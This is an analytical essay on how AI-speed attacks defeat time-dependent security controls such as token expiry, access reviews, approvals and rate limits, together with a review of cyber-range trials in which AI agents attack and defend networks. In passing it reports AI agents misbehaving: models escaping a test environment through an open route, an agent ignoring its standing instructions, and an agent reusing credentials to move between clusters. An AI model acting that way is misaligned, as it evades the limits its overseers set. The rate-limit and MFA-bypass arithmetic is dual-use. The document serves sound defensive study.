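A company can often reduce the danger from a flaw without rushing out an untested patch. FedRAMP lets providers do this first, for example by making the vulnerable service unreachable from the internet, and fully fix the flaw later. Blocking one web page at the firewall takes minutes and is easy to undo, and engineers can then test the patch at their usual pace.

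### What expiry still does

An access token is a string that a system issues after a login and accepts in place of a password until it expires. An intruder who steals a fresh 60-minute token at the start of the 480-minute attack from the earlier example needs seven replacements to finish. At tenfold speed, the attack takes 48 minutes, and the first token lasts to the end.

A stolen token is rarely fresh, which helps the defender a little. If its age is random, there is only a 20% chance that it will last the 48 minutes the fast attack needs. But software that finds ten tokens can use the newest, and the chance that at least one of them lasts long enough is 89%. Five-minute tokens would make expiry an obstacle again, since an attacker who started with a fresh one would still have to replace it nine times during the fast attack. However, the service that issues the tokens would become critical,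 because everyone would lose access within five minutes of its failure.

Anthropic lists expiring tokens among the controls that hold even against an attacker with unlimited patience. That is right, since an expired token stays useless however often someone tries it. But a fast attacker may use a token before it expires. Anthropic also advises giving each token access to very little, which is more dependable against a fast attacker because that limit holds at any speed.

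Short key lifetimes work best when time passes between theft and use. In a news story that gcp-lopo (2025) reposted, a security company saved fake Amazon cloud keys on a code-formatting website, and someone tried to use them 48 hours later. Real keys with a 60-minute lifetime would have expired 47 hours before that attempt. Attackers could shorten this delay by using a program that tests every key within seconds of finding it.

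Token expiry can also determine when a response contains an intruder. Some services verify a token's signature without checking with the issuer that the token is still valid, so disabling an account does not stop them accepting tokens already issued. Suppose software disables an account after 18 minutes, as in the earlier example of isolation authorised in advance. An intruder with a newly issued 60-minute token can keep using it at such a service for most of an hour, until it expires.

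Token expiry doesn't keep out an intruder who can renew the token. Programs hold a longer-lived secret, or run on a machine that the issuer trusts, so they can request a new token whenever the old one is about to expire. An intruder who controls the machine can make the same request, and attack software can keep doing so all night. The intruder's access then lasts as long as the secret stays valid or the intruder controls the machine.

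Particle.news' *Exploit-Driven Hacks Overtake Credential Abuse in Cloud Breaches, Google Warns* describes a case in which a malicious software package called QuietVault stole a token for GitHub, where companies store code. The attackers used the token to exploit a trusted link between GitHub and Amazon's cloud. Such links spare companies from storing permanent Amazon keys, but anyone who can pass as the trusted GitHub project can request temporary ones. Shortening the temporary keys' life would probably not have helped much, because the attackers could have requested new ones. A fixed limit on how long renewals can continue before a person must log in again does help, as do credentials bound to hardware that an intruder can't copy.

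### Reviews and the life of a weakness

In a quarterly access review, managers check who can use which systems and remove permissions people no longer need. An unneeded permission lasts 45 days on average before the next review, and 90 at most. Reviews are very unlikely to interrupt even a slow attack. The chance that a review falls within a given eight-hour intrusion is about 0.4%, and shortening the intrusion to 48 minutes lowers it to 0.04%.

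Reviews are more exposed to an increase in the number of attackers. Suppose attackers capable of finding a leftover permission come along at random, once a year on average. The chance that at least one arrives while it lasts is

1 − e^(−λt)

where λ is the rate of arrivals and t is how long the permission lasts. For 45 days this is about 12%. If cheap automation brings ten times as many attackers, it rises to 71%, and the company would have to hold its review every nine days to get back to 12%. Few managers would read the list with much care by the third month.

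Tying the check to an event avoids that. A company can remove permissions on the day someone changes jobs, and Pathak's software checks each new machine against every known flaw as soon as the machine appears. Whatever a review removes stays removed, so a completed review protects against fast and slow attackers alike.

Annual penetration tests, in which a company hires professionals to try to break in, go out of date in the same way. Code that goes live the week after a test may run untested for nearly a year. Anthropic recommends running automated penetration tests as part of each software release and having an AI agent regularly attack the company's own systems from outside. These tests can find a flaw before an attacker does, but someone still has to fix it, and the fix is subject to the same delays as any other patch.

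Log reviews are different because they are a form of detection. An employee who reads the week's logs on Monday may discover an intrusion that set off no alert. But detection can take up to a week, which is long enough to complete most data thefts.

### Comparing an interval with an attack

Let T be the interval between a control's actions, and W the time each action needs to take effect. Let A be the time the attacker needs, counted from the moment the opening appears: the publication of a patch, the theft of a token, or the intruder's entry in the case of a log review. If the opening appears at a random point in the interval, the chance that the control acts in time is

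(A − W) / T

with any result below zero counting as zero and any above one as certainty. In the table, W is one day for patching and zero for the rest, which is generous to the reviews because it assumes that the reader spots the problem and stops it at once.

| Control | Time the attacker needs | Chance of acting in time |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token without renewal | 480 minutes | 100% |
| 60-minute token without renewal | 48 minutes | 80% |
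| Monthly patching | 63 days (average, 2018–19) | 100% |
| Monthly patching | 4 days (PaperCut campaign) | 10% |
| Weekly log review | 2 days (median time to theft) | 29% |
| Weekly log review | 72 minutes (fastest quarter of thefts) | 0.7% |
| Quarterly access review | 2 days (median time to theft) | 2% |

Compression makes no difference while A is longer than T + W. Once A is shorter than that, the chance that the control acts in time falls at least in proportion to A. If the PaperCut campaign had started after two days instead of four, monthly patching would have been in time for 3% of organisations instead of 10%.

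The formula assumes that the attacker doesn't know the schedule. Many schedules are easy to learn, and an attacker who knows that a company patches on the first of the month can save an exploit for the second. Against such an attacker the control is dependable only if

T + W ≤ A

A company that needs one day to test and install a patch would have had to check for new patches at least every three days to be sure of beating the PaperCut campaign. For React2Shell, where A was a matter of hours, a one-day installation would have been too slow even with constant checking. The company would have had to cut the installation time as well, or make the service unreachable until the patch was installed.

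## Controls that do not depend on a fast response

If a company can't install a patch in time, it can make the vulnerable service unreachable, so it no longer matters how soon an attacker has a working exploit. Several other controls also work regardless of the attacker's speed, though they can fail for other reasons.

### Network paths that do not exist

Software can attack another machine only if it can send messages to it. A build server, which turns source code into finished programs, usually doesn't need access to the customer database. If no network route connects the two, an intruder on the build server can't reach the database, however fast they work. If the route runs through a third machine, the intruder has to break into that machine first, which might take a human operator an hour and software six minutes.

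Anthropic recommends enforcing the separation at the receiving end. Each program has its own cryptographic identity, and the database accepts connections only from programs listed in its policy, so being on the right part of the network is not enough to get in.

Often only a rule blocks a network path, and anyone who can edit the rule can open the path. An intruder with a network administrator's account could make that change in seconds, so the right to edit the rules needs its own protection. Companies also overlook existing paths. OpenAI's test environment had one permitted route out, and the models escaped through it. Anthropic advises keeping an inventory of everything reachable from the internet and shutting down whatever nobody uses.

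### Credentials that cannot leave the device

An intruder who copies a password or token can use it from anywhere. A hardware-bound credential is a secret key stored in a chip that never releases it. At login, the server sends a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server checks the signature. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US standards agency's digital identity rules, requires keys of this type to stay in a separate processor or a hardware-protected isolated environment.

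Guessing the key is impractical even for a very fast attacker. NIST requires a strength of at least 112 bits, which means about 5 × 10³³ possible keys. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 160 trillion years to try them all, and one a million times faster would still need 160 million years. An attacker could find the key much sooner only through a mathematical shortcut or a flaw in the device.

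An intruder who controls the device can still log in by having the chip sign requests, but only through that device. The agent at Hugging Face read valid credentials and used them to move between clusters, which it could not have done by copying keys of this kind. Responders also have less to do, because isolating the device ends the intruder's use of the key.

*Enforcing Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework*, a guide from the industry group IDSA, proposes that a company's own AI agents hold no credentials. A gateway between the agent and the database adds the credential to each request it permits, so an attacker who takes over the agent finds no credential to copy. The attacker can still send requests through the gateway, however, and the damage depends on what the gateway permits.

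### Narrow permissions

Companies usually give an AI agent access to a whole tool, such as the payments system. *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a narrower grant that lets the agent move at most $3,000, to one named payee, once, before Friday. An intruder who took over an agent with access to the whole payments system could empty the account in seconds, but under the narrower grant they could at most send $3,000 to someone the company meant to pay anyway.

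Permissions that are reasonable separately can be dangerous together. The newsletter Resilient Cyber gives the example of an agent that may read the customer database and send email, and so can email customers' records to a stranger without breaking any access rule. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), which announces a security guide for companies that use such agents, warns that traditional access controls won't stop an agent from misusing legitimate permissions. One remedy is "least agency", which limits what an agent can decide as well as what it can reach. For instance, the agent can fill in the blanks of a fixed database query but can't write its own commands.

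Speed still matters when a permission has no limit on quantity. Suppose a support account may open any customer's record, one at a time. A person might copy 300 in a day, while a program could copy a million over a weekend. A cap of 300 a day would limit both to the same number. Such caps are useful because organisations are often slow to respond to misuse of valid access. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* cites a Ponemon Institute finding that organisations took 67 days on average to contain an incident caused by an insider. In that time, an attacker could copy about 20,000 records through the capped account.

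### Approval that blocks until someone answers

A manager who approves large transfers may be as slow as an on-call analyst, but if the manager is asleep, the transfer doesn't happen.

Suppose that copying the data out in the earlier 480-minute attack requires a manager's approval. At tenfold speed the intruder reaches that step after 36 minutes instead of 360, but must then wait for the manager, possibly for a whole weekend. If the manager refuses, the attack stops there. A slow manager also delays legitimate requests, but the delay does not help the attacker.

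This works only if the system that carries out the action blocks it until it is approved. Telling an AI agent to ask first is much weaker, because the agent may ignore the instruction. Resilient Cyber calls this a soft boundary and cites an incident at PocketOS in which an agent completely disregarded its standing instructions. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* places enforcement in the network and in the software that runs the agent, rather than in the prompt.

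Even a properly enforced approval can fail through fatigue. Many companies confirm logins by sending a prompt to the employee's phone, and an attacker who has the password can trigger one prompt after another until the employee gives in. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022) calls this "push bombing". If a user wrongly approves one prompt in 100, the chance of at least one approval in n prompts is

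1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance is 10% for ten prompts and 63% for 100. The formula assumes that users check the hundredth prompt as carefully as the first. They are probably less careful by then, although some would get suspicious and report it. NIST recommends limiting the number of prompts since the last successful login. With a limit of three, the chance falls to 3%.

NIST has also stopped accepting prompts that show a code on both screens and ask the user whether they match, because people tap "approve" without comparing. The user now has to transfer the code from one device to the other, for example by typing it. Choosing it from a short list isn't enough, since a random tap on one of three codes is right a third of the time.

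Deception also works on attentive people. SecurityWeek reports CISA's assessment that typing a number protects against push bombing but not phishing. A fake login page can show the victim the number from the real one, and the victim types it, thinking they are logging in. Approvals inside a company have a similar weakness if the approver sees only the requester's description. The approver needs to see what the system will do, and the approval has to cover exactly that. Otherwise an intruder can get a harmless payment approved and then change the account number.

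Requiring two approvers helps if they judge independently. If each wrongly approves one request in 100, both will wrongly approve the same request one time in 10,000. In practice, the second approver will often approve a request because the first did, and a good cover story may convince both.

Overload is the failure that automation makes most likely, and it can happen without an attacker. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each request can handle 240 in an eight-hour day. If the company's own AI agents make 2,400 requests a day, the reviewer can give each one 12 seconds or let the backlog grow by 2,160 a day. Cloudflare warns that asking a person to approve every step leads to "reflexive clicking" and would reserve approvals for decisions that warrant them. Rosenquist, in *Anthropic AI Security Framework is a Start but Fails to Deliver*, argues that the framework would have to remove most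 human approvals to stay effective. That is probably right for routine steps, but a company that deletes old backups twice a year can easily wait for two people to approve each deletion.

When a control blocks work, companies are also tempted to build emergency routes around it. If a system automatically approves any request that goes unanswered for half an hour, the approval becomes a racing control, because someone has to refuse in time. An intruder will make the request when nobody is likely to answer, such as on a Saturday night. NIST's rule for login prompts has a safer default, which makes a prompt invalid if nobody completes it within ten minutes.

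Some emergency routes are necessary. A hospital can't keep a doctor waiting for a patient's records, but its emergency route can allow reading and still block deletion. An employee who loses a phone needs a way to register a new one, but an intruder who persuades the help desk to register the intruder's phone no longer needs the employee to approve anything. An emergency route should therefore also require something an intruder is unlikely to have, such as a hardware key from the office safe.

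### Waiting periods

A bank might hold every transfer to a new payee for 24 hours. Faster attack software can't shorten the hold, but a fraudulent transfer still goes through if nobody objects before the hold ends.

A waiting period is a blocking control that also gives the defender a fair chance to respond in time. Detection and response have to take less than 24 hours, however fast the rest of the attack runs. A team that needs 120 minutes has 22 hours to spare at any compression factor. This spare time is much more dependable than time gained by making the attacker work harder, because the waiting period is measured by the bank's clock.

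A hold still helps only if the team responds before it ends. A 24-hour hold that began when the agent entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday would have ended on Sunday, before the company cut off the agent's access on Monday. To cover Schwartau's 64 hours between Friday evening and Monday morning, plus two hours for the response, a hold would have to last 66 hours or count only working time. The warning also has to go somewhere the intruder can't reach, because if the bank sends it to a mailbox the thief controls, the thief can delete it.

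Waiting periods add up only if each one must end before the next can begin. An intruder who starts ten 24-hour holds at once waits one day, not ten, so adding more holds helps less than it seems to.

Very short delays do little without a cap on the number of attempts. After five failed attempts to log in with a fingerprint or face, NIST requires a wait of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and after 50 failures the system must switch that method off. These limits rise to 10 and 100 failures if the system also checks for fakes. Delays of 30 seconds add only about 22 minutes to the full 50 attempts. The cap matters more because it holds the chance of a false match across all 50 attempts to about 0.5%, even at the highest rate NIST allows, one in 10,000 per attempt.

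### Offline backups

An offline backup is a copy of the data on a disk or tape that is kept disconnected. Ransomware could encrypt every connected machine in a minute without affecting the backup. The backup does not stop the attack, but the company can use it afterward to restore what it lost.

A company that restores from a backup loses whatever changed since the last copy, which for a weekly backup means three and a half days of work on average. It also loses the time that restoring takes, which grows with the number of machines the attacker reached. A backup can't undo theft, so an attacker who copied the data before encrypting it can still threaten to publish it.

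The disk has to be connected while the company updates it. If this takes two hours a week, an eight-hour intrusion that starts at a random time has a 6% chance of overlapping with the update, and a 48-minute intrusion has a 1.7% chance. Compression therefore slightly favours the defender, but an intruder who stays hidden for a week will find the disk connected. Alternating between two disks keeps one of them offline at all times, but an intruder who quietly corrupts the data for a month can spoil both. The company can guard against this by keeping some much older copies and testing that they restore properly.

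### Impossible or only tedious

Anthropic's 2026 guide for companies that use AI agents proposes a different test for any control, which Hardt quotes as "does this make the attack impossible, or just tedious?" Friction is protection that comes from making an attack tedious. Anthropic's examples are extra machines to pass through, limits on the rate of attempts, services on unusual network ports, and login codes sent by text message. Anthropic expects all of them to be much less effective against software that can persist through tedious work.

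Password storage can use both kinds of protection. NIST requires systems to store passwords in a scrambled form that is deliberately slow to compute, so a thief who steals the file needs more time for each guess. It says the amount of computation should increase as computers get faster. It also recommends scrambling the passwords a second time with a secret key kept in protected hardware, which makes guessing practically impossible as long as the key stays secret.

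Hardt accepts the test but thinks Anthropic's expiring tokens fail it, because expiry only makes theft tedious. In Hardt's view, theft is impossible only if the key can't leave the device. The 48-minute attack supports the objection to expiring tokens because it can finish on a single 60-minute token.

Friction depends on how much effort the attacker will spend, whereas time compression is a problem when the defender has to act quickly. A control can have either weakness, both or neither:

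| | More effort does not get the attacker past it | Enough effort gets the attacker past it |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody has to act during the attack** | No network path to the database | Service on an unusual port |
| **Someone has to act in time** | Analyst disables a stolen account | Analyst blocks the address an attack comes from |

Disabling a stolen account keeps the intruder out however many times they try again, but it comes too late if the data has already been taken. Running a service on an unusual port requires no response from staff, but a program that tries every port will find the service. Blocking an address has both weaknesses, because the analyst has to act quickly and the attacker can switch to another address.

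Friction can also give a responder more time, but compression reduces that benefit. An extra machine that takes a human operator 60 minutes to pass lengthens the 480-minute attack to 540 minutes and raises the break-even compression from 4 to 4.5. At tenfold speed, the extra machine adds six minutes, and the attack still finishes more than an hour before the defender's 120 minutes are up.

### When a rate limit is more than friction

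Anthropic calls rate limits friction in its guide, but Resilient Cyber's account of that guide lists them among the hard boundaries that an agent can't override. A rate limit is friction if the attacker can spread the attempts, and a hard boundary otherwise.

Some logins ask for a six-digit code after the password and generate a fresh code for each attempt, so every guess has a one in a million chance of being right. If the system allows five attempts an hour, guessing the code for one account takes an average of 200,000 hours, or about 23 years, however fast the attacker's software is. The limit effectively stops an attacker who wants one particular account.

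An attacker who has the passwords to 10,000 accounts, and needs to get into only one of them, gets 50,000 attempts an hour under the same limit and first succeeds after 20 hours on average. Two published limits give similar results. OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, a check from a widely used web security standard, allows no more than 100 failures an hour on an account. NIST requires services to disable a login method after at most 100 consecutive failures, a number it chose with six-digit codes in mind. But a successful login normally clears the count, so an attacker could make 99 guesses a day on each account whose owner logs in daily.

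| Attempts on each account | Average time, one account | Average time to first success, 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 an hour | 23 years | 20 hours |
| 100 an hour (OWASP's maximum) | 14 months | 1 hour |
| 99 a day (just under NIST's cap) | 28 years | 1 day |

A limit therefore sets a minimum average attack time only if the attacker can't spread attempts across accounts. Counting failures across the whole service restores that minimum. At 1,000 failures an hour in total, the first success takes 1,000 hours on average, or about six weeks, however many accounts the attacker tries. But an attacker could use up the allowance to lock everyone out. The glossary entry *Rate Limiting* recommends additional limits for each network address, address range, region and device, so that an attacker has to spread attempts over all of these at once.

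Microsoft had a limit that an attacker could get round even on a single account. Hason (2025), in *Oasis Security Research Team Discovers Microsoft Azure MFA Bypass*, describes a login that allowed ten wrong codes per session but let anyone with the password open many sessions at the same time. Each code stayed valid for about three minutes, long enough for the researchers to try 3% of the million possibilities, or roughly 170 a second. After 24 such rounds, about 70 minutes in all, the chance of success was

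1 − 0.97²⁴ = 52%

The account's owner received no warning. The original limit failed because it counted attempts per session, and an attacker could easily create new sessions. In October 2024, Microsoft introduced a permanent fix, a much stricter limit that begins after a number of failures and lasts about half a day. NIST closes a similar gap by requiring that sending a new code not reset the count of failures.

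### What an attempt costs

Anthropic distrusts friction because it assumes an attacker with what Hardt summarizes as "unlimited patience and near-zero per-attempt cost". *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a review of Anthropic's guide, objects that attackers pay for the tokens their AI agents use and that nobody has an unlimited budget. It still considers the assumption probably true enough for now, and calls the test the guide's most useful idea.

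The objection is weak when the attack is guessing, because an attacker can have a language model write a short script once and let the script guess for almost nothing. If the model instead handled each attempt on a six-digit code, at one cent per attempt, a success would cost $10,000 on average.

Cost matters more where every attempt needs fresh judgement, such as finding a way through an unfamiliar machine. Suppose getting through one extra machine costs an attacker $5 in tokens. That wouldn't deter someone hoping to extort millions from a large company. But a criminal who attacks 10,000 small firms and expects to make $3 from each would spend $50,000 to earn $30,000, so the extra machine protects those firms. If the cost fell to $1, the campaign would make a $20,000 profit.

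## What happened when autonomous attackers met defended networks

The attack and response times so far come from different sources, so comparing them takes some guesswork. Researchers can measure both at once in a cyber range, a simulated network of machines and services with deliberate weaknesses and a goal for the attacker to reach. They can also run the same attack with and without a defender.

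Many ranges have no defender, so they can show whether an attacker is able to finish but provide no detection or response time to compare with the attack. The attack's speed is also hard to interpret, because the attacker has no reason to avoid detection. The score doesn't reflect how many alarms the attack would set off on a real network.

### Ranges with nobody on guard

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a range called The Last Ones that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared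 with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Later models soon overtook that result. AISI reported that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, an industrial range that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. In July Claude Opus 5 finished The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts, according to AISI findings cited in onyxdigital's *It was in the system card*. Anthropic did not train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and thinks its skill probably comes from general improvement. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to let anyone download it, succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts in a joint test by AISI and its US counterpart (UK AISI / CAISI (2026)).

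None of these results gives a time for the inequality, because AISI's charts plot steps against tokens used, not minutes. AISI said in April that it would test models on ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* still listed active defenders and penalties for alerts among the features its ranges lacked. As of late October, no post title on AISI's blog had announced a result from a defended range.

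### Adding a defender

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) used AI agents as both attackers and defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. In all their defended trials, the attacker was Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model from Alias Robotics, the security company where most of the researchers work. The attacker started with little more than an address to attack. The defender knew the network's layout, had administrator access and could read the output of its monitoring tools.

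The smaller trials lasted 60 minutes each and used MHBench, an open-source range. The attacker's score was the number of "flags", or marker files, it captured. The times below are for Opus 4.6 as the defender, but alias2-mini lost the same number of flags in each case.

| Defence | Flags lost, 6 machines | First flag lost | Flags lost, 30 machines | First flag lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 29 min | 20 of 30 | 22 min |
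| One defender on one web server | 4 of 6 | 53 min | 18 of 30 | 34 min |
| One defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | – | 0 of 30 | – |
| One defender in charge of all machines | 0 of 6 | – | 0 of 30 | – |

A defender on a single web server delayed the first loss by 24 minutes on the small network and 12 on the large one. It could not do much more, because the attacker went through other servers with the same weakness.

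The last two rows don't measure response time, even though the defenders appear to have won completely, because the defenders began locking down machines without waiting for an alert. They finished the first round of changes in 3 to 15 minutes, well before the attacker could have taken a flag. On the larger network they also made every server unreachable, which would stop an attacker of any speed but would also shut out customers. Since the score counts only flags, a defender that takes the whole company offline still gets a perfect score.

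### Two larger networks

The more realistic trials used two networks from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for armed forces and governments. One network imitates a technology company with about 20 machines. The other, from a military exercise, imitates a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15 machines between them. Each defender ran once on each network, starting 30 minutes before the attacker. Detection and containment times below count from the attacker's start.

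| Network | Defender | Length of trial | Machines lost | Detection | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 | – | – |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 | About 20 min | Never |
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 | About 2 h | Never |
| Military | None | About 48 h in several sessions | 16 | – | – |
| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 | Never | Never |
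| Military | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 | 32 min | 48 min |

On the enterprise network, alias2-mini detected the attacker about six times sooner than Opus 4.6 did but still lost as many machines as an undefended network. After 1 hour 44 minutes, the attacker had copied the password hashes of every account in the company's Windows domain, the system that manages its users and machines. alias2-mini had first detected the attacker 84 minutes earlier, so it had time to respond, but it took no useful action. It changed no passwords, and after four hours it locked itself out while trying to tighten its own security.

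Opus 4.6 detected the attacker much later but delayed it for longer, mainly because it changed the domain's passwords and the attacker had to find the new ones. It did not change the factory-set passwords on the monitoring tools, which eventually let the attacker compromise the network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that this defender increased the time to compromise from 4 hours 11 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes.

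That figure covers the whole trial, but the attacker had the domain's password hashes after about four and a half hours. The attacker took about 2.6 times as long to reach that point against Opus 4.6 as against alias2-mini. The drop from 11 lost machines to 6 is also less certain than it looks. In another undefended session, lasting 5 hours 4 minutes, the attacker took only six machines because some workstations crashed.

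Small differences in time are even less informative, because on long runs the attacking agent sometimes stopped and waited for an operator to type "continue". Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did not measure how often this happened or how much time it took. The 34-minute difference between the undefended enterprise trial and the one with alias2-mini could easily be due to chance.

### A response that may not have been needed

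The Opus 4.6 defence of the military network most clearly measures detection and response together. The defender recognised the attack after 32 minutes and needed another 16 minutes to block the attacker's address on the firewalls and mail servers. The attacker spent the next six hours looking for a way round the block but did not take over any machines.

The break-even compression, or how much faster the attack could run before it outpaced this defence, depends on which loss the defence has to prevent. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours to take the whole network, 60 times as long as the 48-minute response. But it already held three machines, all firewalls, by the end of its first undefended session, which lasted 4 hours 10 minutes. For an organisation that can't tolerate losing a firewall, the break-even compression is therefore at most about 5, and lower if the first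 firewall fell early in that session.

The trial with alias2-mini casts doubt on how much the response contributed. That defender put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the network's firewalls, and it watched the internal network while the attack took place elsewhere. It never detected the attacker, yet the attacker took nothing in 4 hours 39 minutes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit protections in place from the start, mainly strong passwords and limits on login attempts.

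This accidental result is more useful for testing time dependence than the successful response, because it comes close to removing the responder while leaving everything else in place. The network still withstood the attack for the length of the trial.

### Twenty more attacks on the same networks

In June 2026, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reported 20 further trials. They used the same two networks, attacking model and two defending models as the April study, and five of the paper's authors had also worked on that study. The trials therefore add more runs of much the same experiment rather than an independent check on it.

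They mainly wanted to know whether an AI agent could pass for a known group of state hackers. They told Opus 4.6 to imitate five such groups and ran each imitation once against each defender on each network. Attacks lasted about five and a half hours, and the defender again had a 30-minute head start.

| | Enterprise network | Military network |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 10 | 10 |
| Detection times (min) | 8, 21, 30, 35, 49, 120, 121 | 10, 14, 16, 23, 35, 90 |
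| Attacker never detected | 3 trials | 1 trial |
| No detection time for other reasons | None | 3 trials |
| Machines lost | 2 to 12 in every trial | None in 9 trials, 2 in one |

Detection times were similar on the two networks, but losses were very different. In one trial on each network, an attacker imitating the same group was detected after 35 minutes. The attacker took six machines on the enterprise network and none on the military one. The fastest detection, after eight minutes, came in the trial with the heaviest loss, where the attacker took all 12 machines, including the defender's own.

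The attacker took nothing from the military network whether the defender noticed it after 10 minutes, after 90 or not at all. This is how a blocking control should behave. If the defence had been a racing control, late detection should have led to more losses. The result is more direct evidence than reasoning from a control's design, because the attacker chose its own steps and was trying to get through.

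On the enterprise network, what the defender did beforehand mattered more than how soon it noticed the attack. Opus 4.6 lost 4.6 machines on average and alias2-mini lost 9.8. Balassone and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to alias2-mini not replacing the passwords already on the machines when the trial began. In the trial with the smallest loss, Opus 4.6 had changed all 18 domain passwords in advance. It took 49 minutes to notice the attacker, but the attacker never got beyond two firewalls. In another trial, Opus 4.6 had left a way into the monitoring tools, and the attacker took control of the whole domain within 84 minutes without being noticed.

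### Whether segmentation made the difference

Balassone and colleagues conclude that the network's layout determined the outcome. Segmentation divides a network into parts and restricts traffic between them, so an intruder in one part can't freely reach the rest. They argue that segmentation kept attackers at the edge of the military network whatever the defender did.

There were 20 trials but only two networks, so anything else that differed between the networks could also explain the split. The enterprise network had factory-set passwords on its security tools, and some passwords worked in several places, while the military network had stronger passwords. Balassone and colleagues call the enterprise network flat, but they also describe it as having seven segments, one more than the military network. The strictness of the barriers and the supply of passwords that open them may each matter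 more than the number of barriers. Repeating the attacks with the two networks' passwords swapped would help separate these explanations.

Anthropic's guidance relies less on network segmentation than on the identity checks described earlier, which makes segmentation a second line of defence, useful mainly when those checks fail. The enterprise trials fit this order, because the attacker crossed several segments with working passwords. In one military trial, the attacker found valid credentials but firewalls kept it from using them to go further, which suggests that segmentation can also work by itself.

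The trials may also have been too short. Five and a half hours is about a ninth of the time the attacker needed to take the undefended military network in April. Balassone and colleagues think longer trials would have ended the same way, because the attackers had run out of options and were repeating themselves. But the April attacker also achieved little in its first session and later took every machine. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that models on AISI's undefended ranges kept getting further as they received more computing power, with no sign of levelling off.

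The military network held for five and a half hours, but that is not enough to conclude that it can't be taken. Even if it held for a full 48 hours, the defender would still eventually depend on a response, and 48 hours would not cover Schwartau's 64-hour weekend.

The one loss on the military network supports this caution. An attacker broke through a gateway and took two machines after the defender's session had ended, so an active defender may have been holding the attacker back until then. Balassone and colleagues count this trial as a marginal success for the defence, but they count an enterprise trial with two lost machines as a win for the attacker. Neither trial meets their own criteria for a compromise, which are control of the domain or the loss of at least three machines. The difference between the networks is still striking, but slightly less absolute than they report.

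### Loud attackers and absent employees

The attacker was also noisy, which probably helped the defenders. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told it to be stealthy, but on the military network it set off 4,157 alerts in the 32 minutes before Opus 4.6 recognised the attack. The researchers expect their results to overestimate how well a defender would detect a careful intruder. A quieter attacker could have gone unrecognised for much longer, though the strong passwords would have worked just as well against it.

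Newer models may not be much better at evading detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the cyber capabilities of AI, gave the OpenAI model 52% for evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On simulated network attacks, Astra scored 100%, up from Sol's 94%. Irregular did not see Astra succeed against fully hardened targets.

The defended trials also all used an attacker, Opus 4.6, that is weaker than current models. In AISI's April comparison, Opus 4.6 completed half the steps of The Last Ones on average. By July, Opus 5 was finishing the whole range in most attempts. A stronger attacker might get through the military network sooner, or find a route that Opus 4.6 missed.

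The 30-minute head start is harder to judge, because real defenders have months to prepare but rarely know that an attack will begin in half an hour. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the head start critical to Opus 4.6's defence of the military network, because the new firewall rules were in place before the attacker arrived.

Nobody was doing ordinary work on these networks, which affected both sides. Attackers sent phishing emails on the military network, but no employees were there to fall for them. Defenders could block addresses and reset passwords without interrupting anyone's work. Even so, one enterprise defender made overly aggressive changes that caused five incidents on its own network, each of which could have been an outage at a real company.

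### Human teams

The defenders in both studies were AI agents with permission to act, so their response times leave out most of the delays in a real SOC. In the earlier worked example, escalation and decision took 55 minutes. Adding that to the AI defender's 48 minutes on the military network would push containment to 103 minutes. The fastest domain takeover on the enterprise network took 84 minutes, so containment would come 19 minutes too late instead of 36 minutes early.

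A human team could also do better in some respects. It might have replaced the default passwords long before any attack, and it would probably be less likely to lock itself out. The 4,157 alerts would be a problem only if the team handled them one by one. At 12 an hour, that would take more than two weeks, but an experienced analyst would soon see that most of the alerts came from one source.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite some research that does involve people. ARTEMIS, a system of AI agents, tested the security of a university network with 8,000 machines and outperformed nine of ten human participants. That trial compared only attackers, so it provides no response time for defenders. They also cite work by Dijk and colleagues on automating part of the defence in Locked Shields, a NATO exercise in which national teams protect networks against live attacks. An exercise of that kind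 could measure how quickly people contain an autonomous attacker. The real incidents described earlier are more informative about human response times than either range study. The incident at Anthropic was contained the same day, and the one at Hugging Face after a weekend.

### No common measure of tempo

Siddik's July 2026 review, which came after both range studies, found that attack and defence have no common measure of speed. Its clearest example of faster defence is Hugging Face's use of AI to reconstruct the intrusion in hours instead of days. That investigation took place after the intrusion, so it doesn't show whether a defender could have acted in time. Siddik concludes that nobody yet knows how to measure the gap between attack and defence in a controlled setting, or how that gap changes as models improve.

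The range studies have not closed that gap, partly because they measure different things. AISI measures steps per token, MHBench measures flags captured in an hour, and the larger trials count lost machines. The length of a trial can't be used as the attack's duration either, because the researchers ended several trials when the attacker stopped making progress.

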